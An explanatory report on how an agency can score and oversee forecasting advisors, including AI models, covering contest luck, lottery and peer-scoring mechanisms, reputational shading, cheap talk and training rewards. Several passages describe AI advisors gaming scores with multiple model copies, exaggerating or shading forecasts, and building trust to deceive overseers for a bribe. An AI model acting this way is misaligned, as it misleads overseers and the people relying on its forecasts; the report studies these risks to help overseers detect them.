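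### Luck at the top of the leaderboard

Even if every advisor is honest, the one with the best score may not be the best forecaster. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The most accurate contestant knew the true probabilities, the least accurate was typically off by about 30 percentage points, and the rest were spread evenly between them. When two contestants whose typical errors differed by ten points competed alone, the more accurate one won about nine times in ten. But in the full tournament, the winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

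The best forecasters lose because they all give nearly the same probabilities and so score nearly the same. The less accurate ones make different errors, and with so many of them, some will err toward what actually happens. Aldous gives a simple case with 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total penalty of exactly 25. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random has an expected penalty of 29, but luck typically moves it up or down by about 1.8. Among a few hundred such people, the winner's penalty is likely to be around 23.

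An overseer who picks the top scorer from a large field will tend to pick someone whose forecasts varied more than the evidence justified, even if no one exaggerates on purpose. Aldous's contestants, for example, were as likely to be too cautious as too bold.

The paradox is strongest when the field includes nearly perfect forecasters. When Aldous made even the best contestants inaccurate by 15 points, the better ones won more often, though still less often than one might expect. He also assumed people's errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so there are fewer distinct sets of guesses that could win by luck.

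MacKay offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether one forecaster's lead over another reflects skill. The lead in average Brier score should be at least twice the typical difference between their forecasts, divided by the square root of the number of questions. If two advisors typically differ by ten percentage points, a lead of 0.02 over 100 questions is fairly convincing. Over 25 questions, the lead would have to be 0.04. MacKay won his department's contest by 0.002 over 64 matches and concludes that he was probably lucky. The rule applies to two advisors chosen before the results are in, so the agency should demand a larger lead from the best of ten advisors.

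There is better evidence of superforecasters' skill than one good season. Aldous quotes research reporting that they stayed accurate over hundreds of questions for two years after their selection. The Good Judgment Project chose a group instead of a single winner, then tested that group on new questions. The agency can likewise keep its best three advisors after the first year and compare them using only their second-year forecasts.

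### Choosing the winner by lottery

Changing the scoring formula can't fully fix the incentive. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic contest is strictly truthful. A contest is deterministic if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner, and strictly truthful if an honest report always gives a better chance of winning than any other. For any set of outcomes, a deterministic contest either picks an advisor or doesn't, so the advisor's report can lead to only a finite number of results. But the advisor can report infinitely many probabilities, so for some beliefs a false report must do at least as well as an honest one.

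They propose choosing the winner by a weighted lottery, which they call ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism). For *n* advisors and one question, each advisor's score is 1 minus its Brier penalty, and

chance of selection = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

Each advisor starts with an equal chance of being chosen, which rises or falls with its performance relative to the others. The chances always add up to 1, and none can be negative because scores lie between 0 and 1. Dividing each score by the total would also make the chances add up to 1, but advisors would then gain by shifting their forecasts towards less likely outcomes, because the total depends on the outcome.

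In the delivery example, A believes 80% and B reports 90%. A's expected score is 0.84 if it is honest, and B's is 0.83 by A's estimate. A's chance of being selected is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505. The table compares this with a contest in which the better score always wins.

| A reports | Chance of winning if the better score wins | Chance of winning under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
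| 91% | 80% | 49.9% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

Under ELF, A does best by being honest, but the lottery gives the two advisors nearly equal chances. With many questions, ELF averages each advisor's chances across them. No advisor's chance can exceed 2/*n*, so with ten advisors, even a perfect one has at most a 20% chance of being chosen.

A second version, I-ELF, chooses more accurately by running a separate lottery for each question and selecting the advisor that wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate advisor becomes almost certain to win. Advisors still do best by reporting honestly, provided that they can't learn anything about one event from the others. This condition fails when the questions are about five antibiotic makers that depend on one factory.

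I-ELF needs a great many questions. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number grows in proportion to *n* log *n*, compared with log *n* for an ordinary contest whose entrants are all honest. Even a perfect advisor wins each I-ELF lottery with a probability of at most 2/*n*, so its lead builds slowly. Their formulas give the number of questions that is enough, in the worst case, to find an advisor within 0.1 Brier points of the best with 95% probability:

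| Number of advisors | Ordinary contest, all honest | I-ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,060 | about 29,600 |
| 100 | about 1,520 | about 444,000 |

Typical cases need fewer settled questions, but the medicine agency will never settle thousands of questions about suppliers. I-ELF suits a large platform with constant short-term questions better than a public body with a few dozen suppliers.

### Scoring advisors against their peers

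Organisers may also dislike lotteries. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) know of no significant competition that has used one of these randomised methods. Their own method, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), is deterministic and is meant to remove the luck that comes from scoring forecasts against a single yes-or-no outcome.

WOMAC scores an advisor on a question by comparing its forecast with the average forecast of the other advisors whose forecasts best matched the actual outcomes. The penalty is the squared distance between the advisor's forecast and that average.

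Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A forecaster who said 6% gets a Brier penalty of 0.88. If the best peers averaged 4%, WOMAC's penalty is 0.0004. Outcomes still matter because they determine which peers count, but one unlikely event no longer greatly worsens a good forecaster's score.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past tournaments. One was Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest, with 50 questions and 1,683 forecasters who had answered them all. The other, from a US intelligence research programme, had 58 questions and 304 forecasters. The researchers repeatedly scored forecasters on a random selection of questions and checked how well those scores predicted the same forecasters' Brier scores on other questions. In both tournaments, WOMAC scores predicted performance on the other questions better than ordinary Brier scores did. Averaging about the top 5% of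 peers worked best, although the exact share made little difference.

Data from past tournaments can't show whether WOMAC makes people more honest, because nobody in them was competing under it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a best reply to honest rivals if forecasters' errors are independent and follow certain common patterns, but only for an idealised contest in which the organiser knows the true probabilities. They say WOMAC itself is too complex for a direct analysis of its incentives.

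A more serious problem for an overseer interested in bold predictions is that WOMAC penalizes an advisor for knowing something the others don't. Suppose one advisor has found a regulator's notice and correctly puts the chance of a supplier failing at 60%, while its most accurate peers say 10%. WOMAC then uses 10% as the target, and the advisor gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the supplier fails. It would have received no penalty if it had copied its peers. An overseer can use WOMAC to identify people who are good at weighing shared evidence, but the agency should keep scoring bold predictions against outcomes.

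### Weighting every advisor by its record

The agency doesn't have to choose a single winner. It can consult every advisor and give more weight to those with better records. Frongillo and colleagues analyse a standard method from machine learning called multiplicative weights, in which

weight = exp(*η* × the advisor's total score) / the sum of the same quantity over all advisors

*η* (eta) controls how quickly the weights respond to performance. The agency can use the weights as probabilities for picking one advisor at random, as Frongillo and colleagues do, or to average the advisors' forecasts. An advisor has the same incentives whether it wants to maximize its chance of being picked or its expected share of the average.

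For *η* below 0.25, they prove that an advisor always has a better option than reporting a probability more than 4*η* away from its belief. At *η* = 0.01, that keeps reports within four percentage points of what the advisor believes. When the method is used as a lottery, the number of questions it needs grows only with log *n*, as in an honest contest.

A small *η* also makes the agency slower to learn which advisor is better. Suppose one of two advisors leads by an average of 0.05 Brier points over 100 questions. That advisor gets about 51% of the weight at *η* = 0.01 and about 56% at *η* = 0.05, but at the higher rate the guarantee only keeps reports within 20 percentage points of what an advisor believes.

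The running ledger described earlier uses the same formula, with the log score in place of the Brier score and *η* set to 1, so its weights move faster. An advisor with a ledger of 42.7 would get 98% of the weight, and the reference forecast, whose ledger is always 1, would get the other 2%. If the advisor then gave another supplier a 60% chance of failing and the reference forecast gave it 10%, the weighted forecast would be 59%. The honesty guarantee of Frongillo and colleagues doesn't extend to weights that move this fast.

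MacKay explains that an average forecast also scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. If one advisor puts the chance that the supplier fails at 60% and another puts it at 20%, their equal-weight average is 40%. The Brier penalty for that forecast is 0.04 lower than the average of the two advisors' penalties, whether or not the supplier fails.

A simple average can be too cautious when each advisor has found different evidence of the same danger. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result that averaging exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than averaging honest ones, since the exaggeration offsets this caution. They don't consider this result a reason to welcome exaggeration. Better methods of combining forecasts adjust the average to be more extreme, and can make use of honest reports.

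The agency can update the weights after every question, a procedure known as online learning from expert advice. Its success is usually measured by regret, which is how much worse it does than the single best advisor over the whole period. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, over *T* questions, total regret grows no faster than the square root of *T*, even if the advisors are strategic. The average regret per question therefore tends towards zero, and its upper limit halves each time the number of questions quadruples. They measure regret against what the best advisor believed, not what it reported, so the guarantee also covers the harm from exaggeration.

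The proof assumes that advisors want to be selected as often as possible and avoid reports that are certain to leave them worse off. It shows only that the agency will do nearly as well as its best advisor, so the agency can still do badly if all its advisors are bad. It also doesn't guarantee a good choice on any particular question, because an advisor with a poor record may be the only one to have noticed that a supplier is about to fail.

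### Copies of one model

If the agency's five advisors are all versions of one model, or different companies' products built on it, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence. For example, if all five put a supplier's chance of failing at 60%, the agency may have only one independent estimate.

Someone can deliberately raise the chance of a lucky win by entering several copies of a forecaster, each with a different bold prediction. In the 2014 basketball contest, someone submitted nearly identical entries under different names, each predicting a different upset. One of those upsets happened, and that entry finished ahead of the eventual winners until Kaggle disqualified it. A developer could do the same with ten copies of a model whose only information is the 10% base rate. Each copy would predict a 60% chance of failure for a different supplier. Each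 bold forecast would lose 0.25 Brier points on average against the reference. But if the suppliers are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten will fail, and the copy that predicted it will beat the reference by 0.65 on that question. To the agency, that copy would look far better than the others, although all ten have the same information.

Contests between copies can also encourage exaggeration. If two copies both assign an event a probability of 80% and report it honestly, they tie, and each has an even chance of winning. If one reports 81% instead, it wins whenever the event happens, so its chance of winning rises to 80% while its expected score barely falls. Monroe and colleagues found that forecasters report almost honestly when each is unsure what the other will report, but a copy can predict another copy's report very well.

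Copies cause problems for the remedies too. If nine of ten entrants in an ELF lottery are copies, the independent advisor has at most a 20% chance of selection, however much better it is. Under multiplicative weights, nine copies with the same record as one independent advisor together get 90% of the weight. WOMAC may use the copies' average as its target, which rewards them for sharing a mistake and penalises an independent advisor for avoiding it. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that forecasters' errors are independent, which is false for copies.

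The agency can treat each family of related models as one advisor and divide a single starting share of the weight among its members. It should ask companies which underlying model they use and compare their forecasts, since two systems that repeatedly make the same unusual errors probably have a common source. Each developer should name one official entry before the questions open. It can submit other versions for comparison, but the agency should not let it replace the official entry afterwards with whichever version scored best.

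Choosing between near-copies usually matters less than choosing between unrelated advisors. If two versions typically differ by two percentage points, and one always gives the true probability, the other's expected Brier score is only 0.0004 worse. The agency can ignore a difference that small, but it should look closely at versions that agree about almost every supplier and disagree sharply about one or two. An average over all forecasts can hide those disagreements, which may involve the bold predictions the agency most needs to check.

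## How the wish for a good reputation changes what an advisor says

Contests push advisors towards exaggeration, but many advisors face no rival and no scoring formula. Instead, an overseer hears their forecasts, sees what happens and forms an opinion of their skill. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) showed in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that an advisor that wants to look well informed can gain by moving its forecast towards what everyone already expects. This contradicts an earlier argument by economists that financial analysts would forecast honestly because their livelihoods depend on being accurate.

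### Why an advisor might play safe

Suppose the agency asks how many packs of the antibiotic its supplier will deliver next quarter. Past deliveries suggest 100,000. The advisor has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 60,000. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, the outcome varies around the public expectation in a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the evidence varies around the outcome in another. The precision of each is one divided by its variance, so more reliable information has higher precision. If the public expectation has precision *ν* and the evidence has precision *τ*, the honest forecast is

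[*τ* / (*τ* + *ν*)] × evidence + [*ν* / (*τ* + *ν*)] × public expectation

With equal precisions, each gets a weight of one half, and the honest forecast is 80,000.

Neither the overseer nor the advisor knows exactly how skilled the advisor is. Once the packs arrive, the overseer works out what the advisor's evidence must have been and compares it with the number of packs delivered. The closer the two are, the more skilled the advisor looks.

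An overseer who assumes the advisor is honest will infer from a forecast of 80,000 that the evidence pointed to 60,000. But the advisor expects about 80,000 packs to arrive, so it expects its evidence to look wrong by 20,000. The advisor would look better if the overseer thought its evidence had pointed to 80,000. An honest advisor with that evidence would forecast 90,000, so this advisor does too. This reduces the weight on its evidence from a half to a quarter. In general, the shaded weight is the square of the honest one.

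An overseer who knows about the shading can correct for it and read a forecast of 90,000 as evidence of 60,000. The advisor then has to forecast 95,000 to give the same impression as before, and 97,500 once the overseer has corrected for that. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that these adjustments never settle at a point where the advisor's exact forecast reveals its exact evidence. Only vaguer reports can remain informative, such as whether deliveries will be above or below the public expectation.

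If deliveries typically vary by 20,000 packs, a rational overseer who hears "below" will expect about 89,000. The typical error is then about 16,500 packs, compared with 14,000 for an honest forecast and 20,000 for no advice. The vague report is still useful, but it reduces squared error by less than two-thirds as much as an honest forecast would.

An advisor no longer has an incentive to shade its forecasts if the overseer commits in advance to judging it only by how far those forecasts are from the outcomes. If the overseer instead tries to assess skill by inferring the advisor's hidden evidence, the advisor has a reason to disguise that evidence. The overseer can therefore learn more by judging only forecast error, even though inferring the evidence seems more sophisticated.

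### Warnings that an advisor keeps to itself

The problem can be worse when the advisor has to answer yes or no. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Reputational cheap talk* (2006) covers this case. Economists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that the speaker gives up nothing by making.

Suppose 10% of suppliers fail, and an advisor's evidence about whether a given supplier will fail is right 80% of the time. If the evidence points to failure, the chance of failure rises to 31%. Survival is still more likely, so an advisor trying to look right will predict survival. At this failure rate, it has a reason to report the warning only if its evidence is right at least 90% of the time.

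A 31% chance of failure is well above the 20% at which the agency should buy the €4 million standby contract. The advisor protects its reputation by keeping quiet about the risk, but its silence costs the agency about €2 million on average. The agency can avoid this loss by asking for a probability and grading it with a proper scoring rule.

### When reputation makes an advisor bolder

Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that forecasters who want a reputation for accuracy are cautious if they are unsure of their ability, but bold if they know it well enough. Well-informed forecasters depart from the public expectation more often and by more, so a large departure can look like a sign of good information. An advisor that knows it is skilled therefore has a reason to exaggerate.

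A large winner-take-all contest also rewards boldness, because everyone whose forecast is exactly right shares the prize. Most rivals forecast near 100,000 packs. If the advisor moves a little below its best estimate of 80,000, its chance of being right hardly changes, because its bell curve is flat at the top, but it would share the prize with fewer rivals. In the model, all contestants put a weight of 0.62 on their own evidence, so this advisor forecasts about 75,000. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the contest motive with the wish for a good reputation and find that the two cancel out only at one exact balance between them.

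An advisor may also exaggerate because it expects the overseer to discount what it says. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that wants to steer the final decision and knows how much weight its advice will get. The running case starts with a weight of 0.3. At that weight, an advisor that believed the chance of failure was 25%, and wanted the overseer to believe it too, would have to say 60%. Discounting every forecast by a fixed amount can therefore cause the exaggeration it is meant to correct.

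### A test for exaggeration and shading

An overseer can look for both distortions by checking whether the advisor's errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, are correlated with its forecasts. An honest advisor's errors should not be, because it would have corrected any error it could predict. If the advisor exaggerates, its high forecasts tend to be too high and its low ones too low, so the correlation is positive. The correlation is negative if the advisor shades, because its high forecasts then tend to be too low and its low ones too high.

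The table applies this to the delivery example, with equal precisions.

| What the advisor does | Weight on its evidence | Forecast | Correlation between forecast and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.50 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Shades to impress an overseer who expects honesty | 0.25 | 90,000 | −0.45 |
| Exaggerates to win a large contest | 0.62 | 75,000 | +0.23 |

When the public expectation differs from question to question, the agency should measure both the advisor's forecasts and the outcomes from the reference forecast. Suppose the advisor's bold forecasts were on average 50 percentage points above the reference, and suppliers failed 30 points more often than the reference implied. Dividing 30 by 50 gives 0.6. Honest forecasts would give about 1, and forecasts shaded toward the reference would give more than 1. The agency can then multiply the gap between the advisor's next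 bold forecast and the reference by 0.6. If the reference is 10%, it would treat a forecast of 60% as 40%.

This takes more data than a single season usually provides. The correlation in the ten deliveries scored by hand earlier was +0.32, but a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance alone more than a third of the time. Detecting a true correlation of +0.23 with 80% probability takes about 150 independent questions.

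An advisor can have a correlation of zero without telling all it knows. An advisor that says only "above" or "below" also passes this test if the overseer translates those words correctly into numbers. The agency therefore also needs the relative score to see how much information the advisor adds.

The test can also mislead if the agency runs it on the average of several advisors' forecasts. Suppose five honest advisors have independent evidence, each as precise as the public expectation. The best combined forecast would give the public expectation a weight of one sixth, but the average of their forecasts gives it one half. The average will therefore look shaded even though every advisor was honest.

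Honest forecasts made from imperfect evidence always vary less than the outcomes do. In this example, they average 80,000 packs when the supplier delivers only 60,000. Newspapers often take such gaps as proof that forecasters follow the herd. They are making the common mistake of comparing errors with outcomes instead of with forecasts.

### What professional forecasters do

Marinovic and colleagues applied their model to the growth forecasts that *Business Week* collected from economists each year from 1972 to 2004. The correlation between forecasts and errors was +0.41. The economists gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, but the model estimated that its reliability justified only 0.13. The estimated role of reputation was so small that the researchers could not rule out that the economists cared only about standing out.

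The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 1,318 forecasts covered only 33 outcomes. The estimate also assumes that the public expectation was the same at the start of every year, so news that all the economists had read can be counted as private information. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence would produce the same pattern, so the correlation can show that forecasts are too extreme but not what causes this.

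Other reviewed studies mostly find exaggeration in analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares look more like herding, since prices react more to recommendations that are further from the consensus. Several studies find that less experienced analysts stay closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they were still building their reputations.

Hiding forecasters' names may not reduce the effect of reputation on their forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were more spread out in an anonymous American survey than in one that published names. Forecasters may send the same numbers to both surveys.

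### A laboratory test with coloured balls

Records of real forecasters do not show what each person privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, controlled this knowledge in an experiment with 94 people. A "reporter" saw the outer shell of a ball, which was blue or orange, and reported a colour to an "evaluator". The colour of the ball's hidden core represented the outcome. Half the time, the ball came from an informative urn, in which the shell and core always matched. Otherwise, it came from an urn in which the shell's colour gave no information about the core's.

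A reporter who saw a blue shell had to report blue, but one who saw an orange shell could report either colour. The evaluator saw the report and then the core, and estimated the chance that the urn was informative. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and the evaluator earned more when it was more accurate. In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80%.

When 80% of the cores are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should still believe there is a 57% chance that the core is blue. Theory therefore predicts that the reporter will lie and say blue. When only 60% are blue, the chance falls to 33%, and honesty can help the reporter's reputation if the evaluator expects it. Experienced reporters chose to be truthful 49% of the time in the 60% rounds and 37% in the 80% rounds. The wish for a good reputation made them less willing to report surprising evidence,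 especially when the public expectation was strong.

The evaluators' average estimates in the 80% rounds show what a surprising report could gain or lose.

| Report | Core | Estimated chance that the urn was informative |
|---|---|---|
| Blue (expected) | Blue | 56% |
| Blue (expected) | Orange | 30% |
| Orange (surprising) | Orange | 59% |
| Orange (surprising) | Blue | 17% |

Evaluators rewarded a correct surprising report (orange) hardly more than a correct safe one (blue), but they penalized a wrong surprising report much more than a wrong safe one. Some of the extra penalty was justified, because the rules required an orange report to be truthful, so a blue core after one proved that the urn was uninformative. But evaluators were also too harsh on wrong blue reports. Given how often reporters lied, evaluators should have put the chance that the urn was informative at 44%, because the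 reporter might have seen an orange shell from an informative urn and hidden it.

Only 15% of reporters responded to the incentives by switching between lying and telling the truth as the theory predicts. About 41% mostly lied in both settings, and 30% mostly told the truth in both.

The researchers also tried computerised evaluators that took every report at face value and calculated the probabilities correctly. Truthful reporting rose by 17 percentage points, to about 66%, in the 60% rounds but did not detectably change in the 80% rounds. The evaluators' trust increased truthful reporting only when the reporter's evidence was strong enough to outweigh the public expectation.

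In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari advises evaluators to judge experts by how accurate their predictions turn out to be. This is sound advice if the agency scores probabilities, but if it only counts right and wrong answers, it would still reward an advisor for always predicting survival.

### Standing by a first forecast

Concern for reputation can also stop an advisor from revising its forecast. In Lukyanov (2026), *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, two experts each make a forecast, receive new evidence and forecast again. The more able expert has more reason to trust the new evidence, so the less able one may repeat a first forecast that it contradicts. The less able expert is more tempted to do this after hearing that the other expert agreed, because the first forecast then seems more likely to be right.

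Lukyanov finds conditions under which a platform should reveal only some agreements, and no disagreements, before experts revise. An expert who is shown nothing then has reason to think the other may have disagreed, which makes it easier to revise. In one worked case, the best rule produces only about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing everything, so an agency need not build a system around it. With an AI advisor, the agency can instead ask for a new forecast in a session that does not show the old one, then compare the two.

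### Building trust in order to spend it

So far the advisor has wanted only to look skilled, but it might also want to build trust that it can use later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person builds credibility by being reliable, and at some point can benefit from exploiting it. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) summarise the usual pattern in such models as a period of trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys the trust.

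Suppose the company that makes the advisor earns €50,000 a quarter from the agency, and each renewal has a 95% chance. Its expected future income is €50,000 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …), or €950,000. Now a rival drug maker offers the company money for a false warning that would move the agency's orders to the rival. Leaving conscience and the law aside, the company gains by accepting if

one-time gain > chance of losing the agency's trust × value of future trust

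where

value of future trust = income per period × chance of renewal / (1 − chance of renewal)

If the company is certain to lose the agency's trust, a bribe has to exceed €950,000. But because forecasts are uncertain, one false alarm is weak evidence of dishonesty. An honest warning of a 60% chance of failure is followed by survival 40% of the time. If the chance of losing the agency's trust is only 20%, the bribe has to exceed only €190,000. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to uncertain information and shows that opportunists can mislead a market repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

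A good record on small questions does little to show whether an advisor is honest or is waiting for a large opportunity to deceive. Both kinds of advisor would forecast small deliveries accurately, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Even if the advisor's running total reached the millions, it would measure only forecasting skill.

The remedy is to limit how much anyone can gain from a single forecast. If the rival makes a 10% profit on the orders it wins, and could offer all of it as a bribe, the agency should move no more than €1.9 million of orders based on the advisor's forecast alone. If checks on the advisor's sources raise the chance of catching a deception from 20% to 80%, the limit rises to €7.6 million. For larger decisions, the agency needs evidence from someone with no connection to the advisor.

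An advisor that is about to be replaced gains nothing from being trusted later, so the agency should check its advice more closely after deciding to replace it. The agency should also keep a record of the company's honesty across model versions. It should test each new version's skill afresh, but the company should still face the consequences of past deception after it releases an update.

Wanting to be trusted later can also discourage people from misleading others when they have an immediate reason to do so. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) reports an experiment in which leaders had private information about a joint investment and often stood to gain more from it than their followers. To protect their credibility, leaders passed up chances to recommend investing, even when doing so could have been profitable.

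### How training could create the same incentives

These studies concern people, or idealised experts in a mathematical model, so applying them to AI is an inference. None of them shows that an AI advisor shades its forecasts to protect its reputation. But as with strategic boldness, an AI system can develop this habit without caring what anyone thinks, if training rewards forecasts that make a good impression or developers keep the versions of the system that produce them.

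User approval is one such reward. People usually rate an answer before anyone knows whether its forecast was right. In the experiment with coloured balls, reporters would have had a reason to always name the more common colour if the evaluator had never seen the core. Similarly, training an advisor on approval could pull its forecasts towards what users already expect. But Price and Stone found that people prefer overconfident advisors, and that preference would pull forecasts towards the extremes. The overseer can't tell from theory which effect is stronger, so they have to check the correlation between forecasts and errors for each version of the advisor.

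Developers also train models on questions with known answers, often giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence mattered. Their model gives an answer and a probability that the answer is correct, and its reward is

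1 if correct, 0 if wrong − (stated probability − 1 if correct, 0 if wrong)²

The second part is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states *p* honestly, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This increases with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

The Brier penalty alone would not work here, because the model chooses the answer as well as the probability. It could give an absurd answer, state a 0% chance of being correct and receive no penalty. Adding a reward for correctness fixes this with the Brier score but not with the logarithmic score. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.04 with the Brier score and −0.30 with the logarithmic score, while the absurd answer gets zero with either. An advisor asked whether a particular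 supplier will fail cannot substitute an easier question, so either proper score would reward honesty there.

Damani and colleagues found that training a language model only on whether its answers were right or wrong made its calibration worse. Training with their own reward improved calibration substantially without reducing accuracy, both on the kinds of question used in training and on others. This is direct evidence that the choice of reward changes how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It does not show that the model will stay calibrated when predicting supplier failures, or after a developer trains it further on user approval.

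Training that rewards honesty can also lose its effect if developers then choose between versions by leaderboard rank, because that brings back the incentives of a contest. The agency should ask the company how it trained the advisor to state probabilities and how it chose which version to sell.

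## Checking claims of importance

Even an advisor trained to state honest probabilities can mislead the agency about how much harm a failure would do. The agency acts on the probability of a failure multiplied by its harm, so doubling the claimed harm of a shortage raises the expected harm as much as doubling its probability would.

A proper scoring rule penalizes an advisor for exaggerating the probability of a failure but not for exaggerating how bad it would be, because the formula doesn't include severity. Outcomes also provide less evidence about severity than about probability. If one supplier in ten fails, nine in ten claims about how bad a failure would be go untested. And if the agency has bought the standby contract, a failure may cause no shortage, so everyone has to guess how bad the shortage would have been without it.

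### Weights that the advisor chooses

The agency could try to bring importance into the score by letting the advisor attach a weight *w* to each prediction and multiplying the relative Brier score by it. An advisor that honestly reports its belief *p* against a reference forecast of *q* then expects

expected relative score = *w*(*p* − *q*)²

The advisor's expected score can't be negative, so it does best by declaring every prediction as important as the rules allow. An advisor that copies the reference expects a score of zero at any weight, so it can do the same without lowering its expected score.

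Giving the advisor a fixed budget, say 100 points to divide among its predictions, forces it to choose but doesn't make it choose well. Suppose it has three predictions:

| Product | Cost of a shortage | Reference forecast | Advisor believes | Expected gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | €20 million | 10% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Skin cream | €0.2 million | 10% | 70% | 0.36 |
| Cancer drug with one maker | €100 million | 5% | 15% | 0.01 |

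The advisor puts all 100 points on the skin cream, where it disagrees most with the analysts and the least is at stake. Charging for weight doesn't help either. If the fee rises with the square of the weight, the advisor's best weight is proportional to (*p* − *q*)², which doesn't depend on what is at stake. The agency would learn only where the advisor thinks the analysts are most wrong, which it can already see by subtracting one forecast from the other.

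The overseer therefore has to set the weights before the outcomes are known. Foster and Hart's conversion of Brier scores into money suggests weighting each forecast by half the cost of a shortage, if the prices of standby contracts are spread evenly up to that cost. The weights for the advisor's forecasts are then €2.5 million for the antibiotic, €500,000 for the cancer drug and €36,000 for the skin cream.

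### How much an exaggerating advisor can convey

The agency can't always work out the stakes alone, because the advisor may have read something the agency hasn't, such as a report that the usual substitute for a drug is also running short. The agency then has to judge how much it can learn about the stakes from an advisor known to exaggerate them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed speaker who can make any claim without penalty and whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's. In the model, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

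Suppose the cost of a shortage is equally likely to be anything from zero to €100 million. The agency wants to prepare for the true cost, and the advisor wants it to prepare for a bit more. The bias, *b*, is that extra amount as a fraction of the €100 million range, so *b* = 0.05 means €5 million. Even with a bias this small, the agency can't rely on exact figures from the advisor, because each time it corrected for the distortion, the advisor would distort the figures further. Exact delivery forecasts were unreliable for the same reason when an advisor was concerned for its reputation.

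Broad categories can survive, because moving up a category would make the agency overshoot what the advisor wants. At *b* = 0.05, the most informative arrangement has three:

| What the advisor says | True cost | Cost the agency prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Up to €13.3 million | €6.7 million |
| Serious | €13.3 to €46.7 million | €30 million |
| Grave | Above €46.7 million | €73.3 million |

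An advisor that knows the cost is €20 million would like the agency to prepare for €25 million. The agency will prepare for €30 million if the advisor says "serious" and €73 million if it says "grave". The advisor truthfully says "serious" because €30 million is closer to the amount it wants.

At the boundary between two categories, the advisor must be indifferent between them. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) shows that in the uniform case, this makes each category wider than the one below it by 4*b*. With *N* categories, the extra widths add up to 2*bN*(*N* − 1) of the scale, so the categories fit only if that is less than 1. At *b* = 0.05, the extra widths total 0.6 for three categories and 1.2 for four, so at most three fit. When *b* is 0.25 or more, not even two fit, and the advisor's words carry no information. With a bias of €1 million, seven categories would fit.

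The top category always covers the widest range, so when an advisor exaggerates, overseers lose the most information about the most serious cases. The advisor in the table, for example, uses the same word for a €50 million shortage and a €100 million one.

The advisor doesn't gain from this on average, because the agency allows for the advisor's bias. In Wolitzky's version, both sides prefer whichever arrangement leaves the agency with the smallest error. With three categories, the agency's typical error is €12.6 million, compared with €28.9 million if it hears nothing. Both would be better off if the advisor could commit to reporting exact figures.

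### Why a ranking can be believed

Overseers can often believe an advisor about which of two shortages is worse, even if it is too biased to be believed about either one alone. *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) explains that ranking one item higher means ranking the other lower, so the advisor cannot exaggerate both.

Suppose an antibiotic shortage would cost €20 million and an antiseptic shortage €5 million, and the advisor wants the agency to prepare for €30 million more than the true cost in each case. With a bias that large, the agency can learn nothing useful from what the advisor says about one product alone, so it asks only which shortage would be worse. Knowing only the order, the agency prepares for €67 million for the antibiotic shortage and €33 million for the antiseptic shortage, the average values of the higher and lower of two costs drawn from the scale.

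| | Antibiotic | Antiseptic | Advisor's loss (sum of squared gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the advisor wants | €50 million | €35 million | 0 |
| What it gets by ranking honestly | €67 million | €33 million | 281 |
| What it gets by reversing the order | €33 million | €67 million | 1,281 |

Reversing the order always adds twice the product of the gap between the two responses and the gap between the two true costs, which here is 2 × 33.3 × 15, or 1,000. The bias cancels out, so the ranking would be just as believable if the advisor were biased toward spending €60 million more on each.

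One comparison reduces the agency's typical error only from €28.9 million to €23.6 million. A ranking of ten shortages reduces it to €12.3 million, about the same as the mildly biased advisor's three categories did. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that, when the items are independent and drawn from the same distribution, a complete ranking approaches full information as the list grows.

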